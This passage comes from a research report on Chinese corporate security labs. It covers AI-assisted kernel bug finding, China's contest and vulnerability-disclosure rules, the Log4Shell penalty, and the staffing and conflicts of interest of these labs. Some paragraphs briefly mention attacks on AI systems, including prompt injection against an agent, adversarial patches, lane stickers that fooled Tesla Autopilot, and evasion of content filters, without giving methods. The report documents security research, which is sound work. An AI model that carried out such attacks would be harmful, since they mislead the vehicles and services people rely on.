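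Tencent Zhuque Lab made a stronger claim in October, when it credited Corvus with finding another kernel flaw, Vghost. The flaw was in vhost, which speeds up data transfer for virtual machines. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) traces it to two changes that were each reasonable. In 2017 developers made the kernel store memory locations it had already checked. In 2020 they postponed another check, and after that the kernel could use an outdated result. Reading either change alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

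Tencent used the Vghost flaw to gain root access on five versions of Linux. Any local user could do this on four of them, but on Ubuntu the user had to belong to a particular group. In one unusual configuration, a virtual machine could also attack its host computer, which Qihoo 360's team had done by other means at Pwn2Own in 2017. A fix came out on 3 August, ten weeks before the full description. By mid-October, there was no public sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

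Tencent credits both kernel findings to Zhuque, not to Keen Lab, whose first Tesla exploit chain had also depended on a Linux kernel flaw. Xuanwu has its own bug-finding system, Atuin, which it tested on CyberGym, a collection of tasks based on known flaws in real programs. The agent typically gets the program's code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Using GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Atuin solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, or 84.0 per cent. Zhipu had reported 68.7 per cent for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

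The gap is about 230 tasks, far too many to be chance. The model was the same, so something else made the difference. Xuanwu's researchers suggest it was the design of the system, its security knowledge and its control over the order of work. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Zhuque's experience that the program around a model matters a great deal.

But different companies ran the two tests, and they may have allowed different amounts of time, computing power or trial and error within each attempt. A general agent given more of any of these might have closed part of the gap. To learn which part of Atuin helped, Xuanwu would have to remove the parts one at a time and repeat the test. And an agent that can trigger a flaw from a description may be unable to find one nobody has described, as Zhuque's confirmed zero-days required.

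## What Chinese rules did to contests and disclosure

Zhuque Lab reported the SCTP flaw it found in 2026 directly to the Linux kernel's developers. Chinese rules allow researchers to tell a product's maker about a flaw, even if the maker is foreign. The government has been much stricter about foreign contests and, since 2021, about what researchers may publish or share with anyone else.

### The end of trips to Pwn2Own

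Chinese teams, including Qihoo 360's, won most of the prize money at Pwn2Own in 2017. That year, Qihoo 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, criticised researchers for taking their discoveries abroad. He said that knowledge of undisclosed flaws "should remain in China", according to CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*. No Chinese team entered Pwn2Own in March 2018.

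The evidence for a ban at that point comes from people who had heard about it, not from a published order. Brian Gorenc, who ran the contest, blamed "regulatory changes in some countries", and a spokesperson confirmed that this meant China. Yang's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others* reports that Chaitin, a Beijing start-up, said the government had told it in late 2017 to stay away from such contests. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that researchers could no longer attend the contests or report flaws to third parties, but could still report or sell them to the products' makers. CyberScoop also contacted ten Chinese researchers, including employees of Tencent, Alibaba and Qihoo 360. Few replied, and most declined to comment on whether anyone had pressured them.

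A written rule came only later, in a notice on contests dated 5 June 2018 from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission. The government released it on 7 September, according to USITO's *Recent policies on managing cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The English text in CSET's *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions* contains no general ban on competing abroad. It forbids contestants abroad from giving foreigners sensitive information, such as vulnerabilities, that may endanger national security or the public interest. It also requires people who work on major state or military projects to report to the police if they take part.

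The notice requires only people with state or military work to report. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) describes it as repeating an existing requirement for hackers to apply to the police before travelling to contests. Such a requirement may well have existed, but the notice does not state it.

The evidence for a general ban in 2018 is therefore indirect but strong. Chinese teams had dominated the contest the year before, and they are unlikely to have all stayed away by coincidence.

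The labs continued to speak abroad despite the restrictions. Keen explained its Tesla attacks at Black Hat in August 2018, a year after Tesla had fixed the flaws, and Baidu's X-Lab presented its adversarial patches in London that December. Neither talk required a zero-day, so research on fooling models could continue in public more easily than contest hacking.

### The Tianfu Cup

The Tianfu Cup, China's version of Pwn2Own, opened in Chengdu in November 2018. Contestants broke into an iPhone X using one flaw in Safari and another in the iOS kernel. According to Security Affairs, the organisers told Apple, and the hackers were to share the details only after a fix. VMware was also preparing a patch for a flaw in its virtual-machine software.

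Under the 2018 notice, contestants also had to report to the police any flaw that might endanger national security, so telling the maker did not keep such a flaw from the state. A Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in 2019 Google found striking similarities between a flaw from the first Tianfu Cup and a hacking campaign against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. The similarities do not establish how the attackers got the flaw.

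A second piece of evidence comes from leaked chats in which employees of i-SOON, the espionage contractor, discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the chats for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The request suggests that i-SOON expected the ministry to have the flaws, but does not prove that the company received any.

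In 2021 contestants demonstrated 30 successful exploits against American software, 40 per cent more than at Pwn2Own that year, according to Benincasa. The prizes totalled $1.9 million, although the 2018 notice had forbidden using large prizes to attract contestants. By 2023 the contest was focusing on Chinese products, including Huawei's.

VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* (2026) reports that the contest returned on 29 and 30 January 2026, after a two-year break, under the Ministry of Public Security. The prize pool was 1 million yuan, or about $140,000. The targets included foreign products such as the iPhone 17 and Windows 11, but the organisers published no results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which flaws the contestants found or whether the makers heard about them.

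### What the 2021 regulation requires

The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They cover hardware and software and set different duties for makers, operators and researchers. The table draws on the regulations' full text, reproduced in *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), and on the legal summary in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021).

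| Who | Required | Only encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| A company that provides a product | Check and fix flaws; report them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days; immediately tell the maker of any faulty component | Reward people who report flaws |
| A company that operates a network | Check and fix flaws in its own systems | |
| A person or lab that looks for flaws | Obey limits on publishing and sharing | Tell the product's maker; tell the ministry or another state database |

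The two days, often given as 48 hours, start when a provider discovers a flaw in its product or learns of one from somebody else, whether or not a fix exists. The provider must name the product, model and version, and describe how the flaw works, the harm it could do and how widely it applies. The industry ministry then shares the information with a police notification centre and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team.

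Many summaries wrongly claim that every researcher must report every flaw to the state. One example is *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) by the USCC, a commission that advises the American Congress. Benincasa wrote that Chinese researchers had to hand over zero-days within 48 hours, but later corrected "researchers" to "organizations doing business in China".

The state may still learn of the flaw. An independent researcher in Shanghai who reports a bug to Tesla has no written duty to inform the ministry, but Tesla would have to do so within two days because it sells cars in China.

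A corporate lab's position is less clear, because the same company may employ the researchers and provide the affected products. If Blade Team found a new flaw in TensorFlow and Tencent used TensorFlow in one of its own products, Tencent would have to tell Google immediately, since TensorFlow would be a component. On one reading, it would also have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days. Scott and colleagues list the unclear distinction between providers and researchers among the regulation's ambiguities, and suggest that the vagueness may be deliberate.

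Researchers also face several limits on what they can make public:

- They must wait until the maker has provided a fix. To publish sooner, they have to consult the maker and apply to the industry and public security ministries, which decide whether to release the information.
- They must publish a repair or preventive measure together with the flaw.
- They must not exaggerate the danger or release tools made for attacks that exploit the flaw.
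- During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's permission.
- They may give an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or individual only if that party provides the product.

The last rule is hard to reconcile with Pwn2Own, where contestants give their flaws to the organiser rather than directly to the makers. The 2018 notice restricted only information that might endanger national security or the public interest, but the 2021 rule covers any undisclosed flaw. The Chinese teams had disappeared from the contest three years before this written rule effectively barred Chinese zero-days from it.

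A provider that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to Duan and Xie. The range for researchers and labs is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These are small sums for Tencent, but the authorities can also suspend a lab's business or revoke its licences.

The regulation appears unchanged, since Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists it as in force and records no later amendment. But China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025). The regulation relies on that law for penalties, so the fines Duan and Xie listed in 2021 may be out of date.

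### The penalty over Log4Shell

The industry ministry soon punished Alibaba Cloud. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, of the company's security team, emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software does. By one estimate, a tenth of digital systems were vulnerable. An attacker could exploit the flaw, known as Log4Shell, with something as simple as a chat message on a server for the game Minecraft. By 9 December Chen had written again to warn Apache that people were discussing the flaw on security forums.

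Chen had followed the normal practice of coordinated disclosure. But in December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about security threats. In a statement, Alibaba attributed the suspension to its failure to tell the ministry sooner.

Benincasa writes that the company also received a fine. Scott and colleagues, who give a more detailed account based on Reuters and the Chinese financial press, describe only the suspension. They mention a $2.8 billion fine against Alibaba in 2021, but in a separate antitrust case. The best-supported version is therefore a suspension without a fine.

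It is less certain which rule Alibaba Cloud broke. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had probably relied on its contract with the company, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the same. Other outlets said the company had broken the new regulation. That regulation could have applied if Alibaba Cloud's products contained Log4j, which is likely because the component is so common. In that case, Alibaba would have been right to tell Apache immediately, but it should also have told the ministry within two days.

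The suspension was mild, but it gave other companies a reason to report more than the rules clearly require. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) take the case as a sign that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' code. Officials may apply the rules that way, but one case with a disputed legal basis is weak evidence that they do.

Enforcement has also been uneven. In 2023 it emerged that the shopping company Pinduoduo had assembled about 100 engineers and managers to find Android flaws and use them to spy on users and competitors. The regulation forbids using flaws to endanger network security, but Benincasa reports no penalty for Pinduoduo.

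### Do the rules supply state hackers?

Cary and Del Rosso argue that the regulation gives Chinese intelligence agencies access to flaws that they could not previously collect. Makers report flaws to the industry ministry, which passes the reports to CNCERT/CC. CNCERT/CC shares information from its database, CNVD, with partner organisations. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

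Some evidence suggests that reports are not reaching the people who could fix the flaws. CNVD's section on industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the industry ministry had been passing new flaws to the makers, those flaws should have appeared in the database once fixes came out. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but received no reports in return. Researchers may also have found or reported fewer flaws, which would explain part of the decline.

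Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the regulation, though it had less than a year of data. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, later found that Chinese state hackers had exploited more zero-days than state hackers from any other country, but this finding does not show how they obtained the zero-days.

Tencent is more directly involved in a second database, CNNVD, which the Ministry of State Security runs and companies join voluntarily. Members in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Benincasa lists Tencent, Qihoo 360 and Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, among the 29 companies in this tier. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements for all 151 members and calculated that the ministry receives at least 1,955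 flaws a year.

That total is correct only if every member meets its quota. The database's public entries do not credit the companies, so readers cannot tell whether Keen, Xuanwu or any other lab supplied a particular flaw. But Tencent's membership is stronger evidence of a link to the intelligence service than the regulation alone, because the service runs the database. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, presented evidence that the service influenced what the database published. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the database delayed publishing serious flaws that hackers could use in the meantime.

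This evidence makes it very plausible that state hackers benefit, but it mostly shows who can see the reports and doesn't link any flaw submitted to the industry ministry's platform to an attack. The platform is open only to Chinese citizens with a Chinese phone number, so foreign researchers know little about what happens inside it.

The value of a reported flaw also depends on how long it stays unfixed. Cary and Del Rosso cite Mandiant's figure of nine days between disclosure and a patch in 2018 and 2019. That leaves attackers little time, but some products take much longer to fix. Daimler needed three weeks just to confirm Keen's findings about Mercedes-Benz cars. Benincasa leaves open why Chinese state hackers remain so effective even though the same researchers report so many flaws to Western companies. Slow patching and victims' poor security may be two reasons.

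The Chinese government says the rules are defensive. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Bloomberg that they "aim to prevent the leakage and unauthorized disclosure" of information about flaws, and that they support direct reports to foreign makers. The regulation does encourage people to notify makers, and its ban on sharing flaws abroad doesn't cover reports to foreign makers. Cary and Del Rosso also accept that the system could help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists.

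American agencies keep some flaws for their own operations too. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the National Security Agency. The American government has a formal process for deciding which flaws its agencies should report to the makers. Unlike China, though, it does not force private companies to report flaws to it before a fix is ready.

### Chinese reports to Western companies

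Chinese researchers continued to report substantial numbers of flaws to Western companies under the new rules. In 2021–2023, the leading Chinese contributors were Cyber Kunlun for Microsoft, the phone maker OPPO for Android and Ant Group for Apple. Benincasa found that Chinese researchers contributed 27 per cent of all the vulnerabilities reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android programme between 2017 and 2023, but this figure does not show whether their share fell after 2021. A company that reports a flaw to Apple can also give it to a Chinese ministry.

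Scott and colleagues looked for a change in the records of five organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. Apple's showed no significant effect. Microsoft's showed a sharp drop, from 59 flaws credited to Chinese organisations in June 2020 to 11 in July, the month the researchers chose as the first public sign of the reporting rule. These are Microsoft's credits to the main companies before and after that point:

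| Company | Before July 2020 | From July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 5 |

The first column covers a much longer period, so the rate of reporting fell less than the totals suggest. The timing also suggests that the regulation didn't cause the drop. Baidu's and Alibaba's credits stopped around early 2019, before the industry ministry published an early draft of the rules that June. Tencent's continued for a few months after July 2020.

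Qihoo 360 accounts for nearly all of the sudden fall. Scott and colleagues think the best explanation is that the American government put the company on a trade blacklist in June 2020. Benincasa instead emphasises that Yuki Chen left that year. Chen had made nearly 70 per cent of the submissions from the Qihoo 360 team that submitted the most to Microsoft. Neither explanation involves the Chinese rules. Credits to individuals and to organisations without a known country rose at the same time, so some Chinese reports may have continued without a company's name. The Microsoft data also ended about six months after the regulation took effect, too soon to measure its long-term influence.

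### Are weaknesses in AI models covered?

The 2021 regulation neither defines "vulnerability" nor mentions AI. Hackers use the word in a broad sense that would include a model's weakness to adversarial examples or prompt injection. But the regulation's procedures suit ordinary software better, because they rely on a provider being able to repair the product.

The rules clearly cover the flaw that Zhuque found in Langflow, because it was in ordinary code that the developers could change. They probably also cover a prompt injection against a particular company's agent, since the agent is a product and its provider can restrict what its tools do. X-Lab's adversarial patch against YOLOv3 fits the rules less well, because the weakness it exploited came from the model's training rather than from one faulty version of a program.

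Keen's lane stickers show why a broad definition could be awkward. The stickers worked on a named car with a known software version, but Tesla mentioned no plan to fix the weakness. If Keen found it today and the regulation applied, Keen might have to wait indefinitely for a repair or ask the two ministries to approve publication. Under a looser reading of the regulation, Keen could publish as soon as Tesla offered a protective measure, such as a check for oncoming lanes.

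Zhuque's work in 2026 suggests that the lab handles the two kinds of flaw differently. It waited for a fix before publishing its account of the SCTP flaw, but it published its prompt-injection results for DeepSeek Harness even though no patch could fully remove that weakness.

This is only one lab, and DeepSeek may have agreed to publication in advance. The test also used dummy tools in a preview version of the software, so officials might treat it as research rather than disclosure of a flaw in a finished product. The amended Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI governance and development, according to the encyclopedia article *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, but this general mention would not settle whether an attack using a misleading sticker or web page must go through the reporting system.

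## How corporate ownership shaped staffing and research topics

The companies that owned the labs chose the staff and paid for the work, though Chinese rules limited what the labs could publish. Tencent took over a team of experienced hackers, some of whom later attacked machine learning systems, while Baidu relied more on people from academic backgrounds.

### Hackers and academics

Keen and Blade drew on people who had spent years breaking into browsers, phones and operating systems. Chen Liang, who had worked on Keen Team's Safari attack, led Keen Lab, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (2016).

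Tencent limited whom it would hire, at least officially. Deng Xin, the director of its PC Manager program, told TMTPost that "crackers", people who break into systems without permission, would never qualify, however skilled. Deng thought they rarely reformed because cracking paid so well.

That rule is hard to reconcile with the leadership of Tencent's best-known labs. According to RUSI, hackers from its list of 40 influential red hackers led both Keen and Xuanwu, and their generation had often learned by probing real targets. Deng may have been speaking only for the PC Manager team, or may have cared mainly about break-ins for profit. An employer would also have struggled to find out what an applicant had done on a hacker forum ten years earlier.

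In 2018, Zhong and colleagues showed a slide introducing four members of Baidu's X-Lab. Three of them, Tao Wei, Yunhan Jia and Zhenyu Zhong, have the title "Dr." The fourth, Weilin Xu, had co-written a 2016 paper on automatically evading classifiers. X-Lab also worked on system security, which has its own heading on the slide. The projects listed there include a version of Linux and a toolkit for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors.

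Alibaba's security researchers usually co-wrote their papers on machine-learning models with university partners, most often Zhejiang and Tsinghua. These joint papers show close academic ties, but not how Alibaba's own staff were trained.

Tencent's Keen lab also worked with academics at two universities on its 2021 study of lane detection. Zhuque Lab could turn to colleagues at Tencent AI Lab, who made up half of the named contributors to its catalogue of attacks on AI. An independent Keen Team would have had no in-house machine-learning department to turn to.

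### People who changed employers

Some researchers carried their knowledge from one company to another. Two academics, Weilin Xu at the University of Virginia and Kang Li at the University of Georgia, helped Qihoo 360 look for bugs in AI software for a 2017 study (Xiao et al.). Both later worked at Baidu. Xu was on its X-Lab team by the end of 2018, and Li was directing security research there by 2021.

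Xu studied ways to fool classifiers before working on software flaws with Qihoo 360, then returned to fooling models at Baidu. This career differs from the usual account, in which hackers gradually discovered machine learning.

Baidu lost some of its researchers. In 2018, Black Hat listed Tao Wei as chief security scientist at X-Lab, which it placed in Baidu USA. By 2020, Wei and Jia both had other affiliations, and X-Lab's best-documented attacks on models ended at about the same time. The departures may have contributed to this, but other Baidu researchers were still publishing attacks on cloud services that year, and the company may have had its own reasons for turning to other work.

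The shopping company Pinduoduo dismissed the hacker Qidan He in 2021. Benincasa reports that he had refused to carry out "hacking attacks" for the company and was dismissed for that reason. He had entered Zhejiang University at 15 and joined Keen Lab, where he worked on phones and Apple computers and won at Pwn2Own. According to his website, flankerhqd, he then built Pinduoduo's security team from nothing. Several well-known hackers publicly took his side over the dismissal, including Keen Lab's founder and a former director of Alibaba's security lab.

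Later evidence makes the account more plausible. Krebs on Security reported that in March 2023 an e-commerce specialist accused Pinduoduo's app of exploiting security flaws to take user data from competitors, and that, according to a technical analysis published three days later, the app had contained a backdoor. Neither shows what Qidan He's managers had asked him to do two years earlier. His website mentions the job but not the dismissal.

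Qidan He moved from hacking phones to working on AI only after leaving Tencent. He is now chief security researcher at the retailer JD.com, where his work includes using AI for security. He is also building OpenCyvis, an open-source phone controlled by an AI agent, which lets users choose the model and inspect the code.

Keen Team's founder, Wang Qi, also had much of his influence on AI security outside Tencent's labs, through his GeekPwn contests.

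### How much depended on one person

A famous corporate lab could depend on very few people. Yuki Chen was a core member of Vulcan, the Qihoo 360 team that did well at Pwn2Own from 2015 to 2017. In 2020 Chen and several teammates left to start Cyber Kunlun with Wenbin Zheng, Qihoo 360's former chief technology officer. Benincasa found that Cyber Kunlun made more than 40 per cent of all Chinese reports to Microsoft between 2021 and 2023, and that Chen made more than 60 per cent of Cyber Kunlun's. Chen therefore made at least 24 per cent of the national total.

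Zinuo Han's job changes had a similar effect on reports to Google's Android programme. Between 2017 and 2020, Han and one colleague, Chong Wang, submitted nearly all the reports from Qihoo 360's leading Android team, and more than half of those were Han's. Han left in 2019, spent a short time on Alibaba Cloud's security team and joined the phone maker OPPO in 2021. The number of Android reports from Qihoo 360 fell as soon as Han left. OPPO's rose sharply from 2022, and by the end of 2023 the company was by far the largest Chinese contributor.

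Han's case is better evidence than Chen's that individuals mattered. Chen left Qihoo 360 around the time the United States blacklisted the company, but Han had left the year before, and reports of Android flaws surged at OPPO after he joined. Benincasa mentions no comparable surge at Alibaba Cloud while Han worked there. The employer probably mattered too, since a phone maker had more reason than a cloud company to pay somebody to look for Android flaws.

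These figures cover ordinary software flaws, and nobody has compiled similar ones for attacks on models. But Blade's TensorFlow record looks much the same, with two people responsible for six of its seven entries in Google's table. If a company's whole reputation in a field depends on two people, a rival can acquire it by hiring them both.

### Did the labs study what served their owners?

Alibaba's research matches its business most closely of the three, because sellers and bots were already trying to get past its filters and CAPTCHAs. Its researchers published how badly Alibaba's own commercial filter did against their attack. The same paper presented TextShield as a remedy, which made the disclosure less damaging to the company.

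In September 2017 Baidu announced that it was investing $1.5 billion in self-driving cars, according to *Tesla’s Big Chinese Investor Has Reportedly Developed Its Own Autonomous Car System* (Meyer, 2017). X-Lab's patches and tracker attacks suited a company that needed reliable object detection. X-Lab also avoided naming anyone's commercial driving system as a target, which may have been convenient for Baidu, which owned Apollo. However, X-Lab's slides opened with accidents involving real cars, including one that hit a fire engine.

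X-Lab was less cautious about cloud services. It named four companies and published how often it had fooled each one's service. The image services that Baidu itself sold weren't among them. Commercial rivalry may explain the omission, or the lab, which was at Baidu's American branch and wrote in English, may have chosen services its readers knew.

Tencent's motives are the hardest to identify because it sold cloud and security services, used AI tools throughout the company, and invested in the car industry. Zhuque's audits of AI tools and of Tencent's own agents clearly served the company. Blade's search for flaws in TensorFlow was less closely related to its business. Tencent may have wanted safer software for its own use, and being the first to announce a serious flaw in a Google product was also good publicity.

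Tencent Keen Security Lab was unusually open about its commercial interests. In its Chinese announcement of the Autopilot attacks, the lab described itself as part of Tencent's cloud and industry division and offered its technology and "industry solutions" to makers of connected cars and other devices. Carmakers were therefore possible customers as well as targets of its research. By then Keen had also published attacks on BMW cars and a Ninebot scooter.

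This gave the lab a reason to make car hacking look alarming. Still, in 2019 it published its failure to hide a lane line discreetly as well as its successes, and printed Tesla's dismissive replies next to them.

Some projects, such as Alibaba's ultrasound attacks and X-Lab's "stealth T-shirt", had no clear link to the owner's main business. Researchers at all three companies also wanted to impress conference audiences and presumably had some freedom to follow their curiosity.

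Qihoo 360's main business was security software, yet its researchers looked for flaws in AI software before Blade did and later reported far more of them. A company evidently didn't need a big machine-learning business to take up that subject. Ownership explains more about the attacks on models. Alibaba's work on disguised Chinese words, for instance, makes most sense for a company that has to filter millions of listings and comments.

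Tencent and Alibaba are in so many businesses that almost any research topic would be useful to at least one of them, so a match between a lab's research and its owner's business does not by itself show that ownership shaped the choice of topic.

### Tencent's stake in Tesla

The clearest potential conflict of interest involved Tesla, Keen's most famous target. A filing on 28 March 2017 showed that Tencent had bought 8.17 million Tesla shares for $1.78 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Buys 5% Stake in Tesla* (2017). The 5 per cent stake made Tencent Tesla's fifth-largest shareholder. Tencent bought some of the shares on the open market and the rest in Tesla's sale of new stock earlier that month, according to TechCentral's *Naspers affiliate Tencent buys 5% of Tesla* (2017). An analyst told Caixin that the investment was "more than just financial" and put pressure on Tencent's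 competitors in self-driving cars.

Keen had announced its first attack on a Model S six months before the purchase, so that can't be why the lab chose Tesla. Keen also kept publishing attacks on Teslas after the purchase.

Tencent's investment also made little visible difference to how long Keen waited to publish technical details of its attacks. The lab published its account of the 2016 attack about ten months after Tesla's fix, and its account of the 2017 attack about thirteen months after. Both came out at Black Hat, an annual summer conference, so its schedule probably explains the timing better than the investment does.

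Tencent's interests also conflicted. As a Tesla shareholder, it would benefit if Keen helped the carmaker fix its cars quietly. But by November 2017 Tencent was reportedly testing a prototype of its own driving system, had a partnership with the carmaker Guangzhou Auto, and held shares in Nio, a Chinese electric-car company that Baidu had also backed, according to Meyer. A company with those plans might not mind if Autopilot looked unsafe. Any suspicion that Keen was biased is therefore almost impossible to test, because Tencent's rivalry with Tesla could explain a harsh report and its Tesla shares could explain a gentle one.

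It is uncertain how much of its Tesla stake Tencent still had when Keen published the lane attack. Tesla (2019) does not list Tencent among the shareholders with at least 5 per cent on 31 December 2018, but Tencent would have dropped off the list even without selling anything. Tesla had issued more shares, so Tencent's original 8.17 million would have been only 4.7 per cent of the new total of 172.6 million. None of the directors in the same document came from Tencent, which suggests that its formal influence over Tesla was small.

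Later evidence of Tencent's stake in Tesla is sparse. Business Insider's *Tesla is going to 'keep blowing our minds'* (January 2023) still called Tencent a backer of Tesla, but it cited the 2017 purchase and gave no current figure.

There is no sign that Tencent's $1.78 billion share purchase changed Keen's findings. Still, readers would want to know about it, and Keen's Chinese announcement in 2019 did not mention it. If Tencent had sold its shares by then, Keen had less to disclose, but it could have removed the doubt by saying so.

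### How much the companies published

The labs' work belonged to a much larger body of research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University that tracks scientific publishing, counted English-language papers on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. These are the totals for some of the most active companies:

| Company | Papers | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
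| Microsoft | 140 | 83.5 |
| Tencent | 128 | 71.1 |
| Alibaba | 125 | 59.4 |
| IBM | 120 | 70.8 |
| Baidu | 52 | 78.5 |
| Amazon | 50 | 47.8 |
| Huawei | 44 | 36.0 |
| Nvidia | 32 | 238.9 |

Tencent and Alibaba were close behind Microsoft, and Baidu was level with Amazon. However, the totals cover whole companies, so a paper counts for Tencent if at least one author worked there, whether in a security lab, at Tencent AI Lab or on advertising. The figures are also a poor measure of Keen's work, because such counts usually miss company white papers like its 2019 Autopilot report.

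Universities published far more than the companies did. China as a whole produced 8,984 of these papers, of which Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together account for at most 305, or 3.4 per cent. Tsinghua alone had 384 and Zhejiang University 341. But papers with an author at one of the three companies averaged two to three times as many citations as Chinese papers generally, which averaged 25.9. Academic partners may explain some of this difference, since a paper written jointly by Alibaba and Zhejiang counts for both.

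China's yearly research output roughly doubled over the period, while US output fell by 9 per cent. Knowledge of adversarial examples was therefore spreading quickly in China independently of the labs, so a company that wanted to study them could hire graduates who already knew the subject instead of retraining its hackers.

### What the owners provided and what it cost

Corporate ownership gave the labs time and access that an independent team would have struggled to get. Keen could spend years on one carmaker's products and run thousands of tests on a real car. Researchers at Alibaba could study the tricks of real sellers and test new CAPTCHAs at scale, and Zhuque could legally attack working agents inside Tencent. Steady salaries also let researchers work on problems that earned no bounty, such as the lane attack, for which Tesla refused to pay.

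A company with a skilled security lab could still have flaws in its software like those the lab found elsewhere. In 2025, a checkpoint flaw became known in one of Tencent's AI programs, in the same kind of code as a flaw that Blade had reported in TensorFlow years earlier.

The main drawback of corporate ownership is that outsiders see only what the company decides to release. A lab that finds an embarrassing fault in its owner's products can fix it without disclosing it. That may be responsible for a live service, but it makes published work a poor guide to which company's models are safest. For example, Alibaba's filter looks weak in a paper by the company's own researchers, while a competitor that never published such a test would look fine.

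Corporate owners can also change a team's plans. Keen Team, for example, had to stop working for outside clients when Tencent took it over. Some skilled hackers avoid this by staying independent. RUSI describes several leaders of university capture-the-flag teams who started their own companies, specialising in areas such as fuzzing and secure software development.

Western corporate labs have many of the same conflicts. Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for zero-days in any company's products, including those of competitors such as Apple and Microsoft. Like Keen, it hired people with a record of breaking widely used software. It later worked with Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, to build Big Sleep, an agent that looks for software flaws, much as Zhuque's bots do.

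Google's Project Zero differs most in how it publishes. It normally gives makers, including Google, 90 days to fix a flaw, then releases the details even if there is no fix. The team's managers can still choose which products to examine, but the fixed deadline makes it harder for Google to withhold an awkward result or favour a business partner. Since 2021, labs in China have needed official permission to publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, so they could not adopt this policy on their own.

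The work of Microsoft's AI red team is closer to Zhuque's internal work. The team attacks Microsoft's own AI systems, often before their release, so its staff have access that no outsider would get. Microsoft also decides how much of the team's findings to make public, as Tencent does with Zhuque's.
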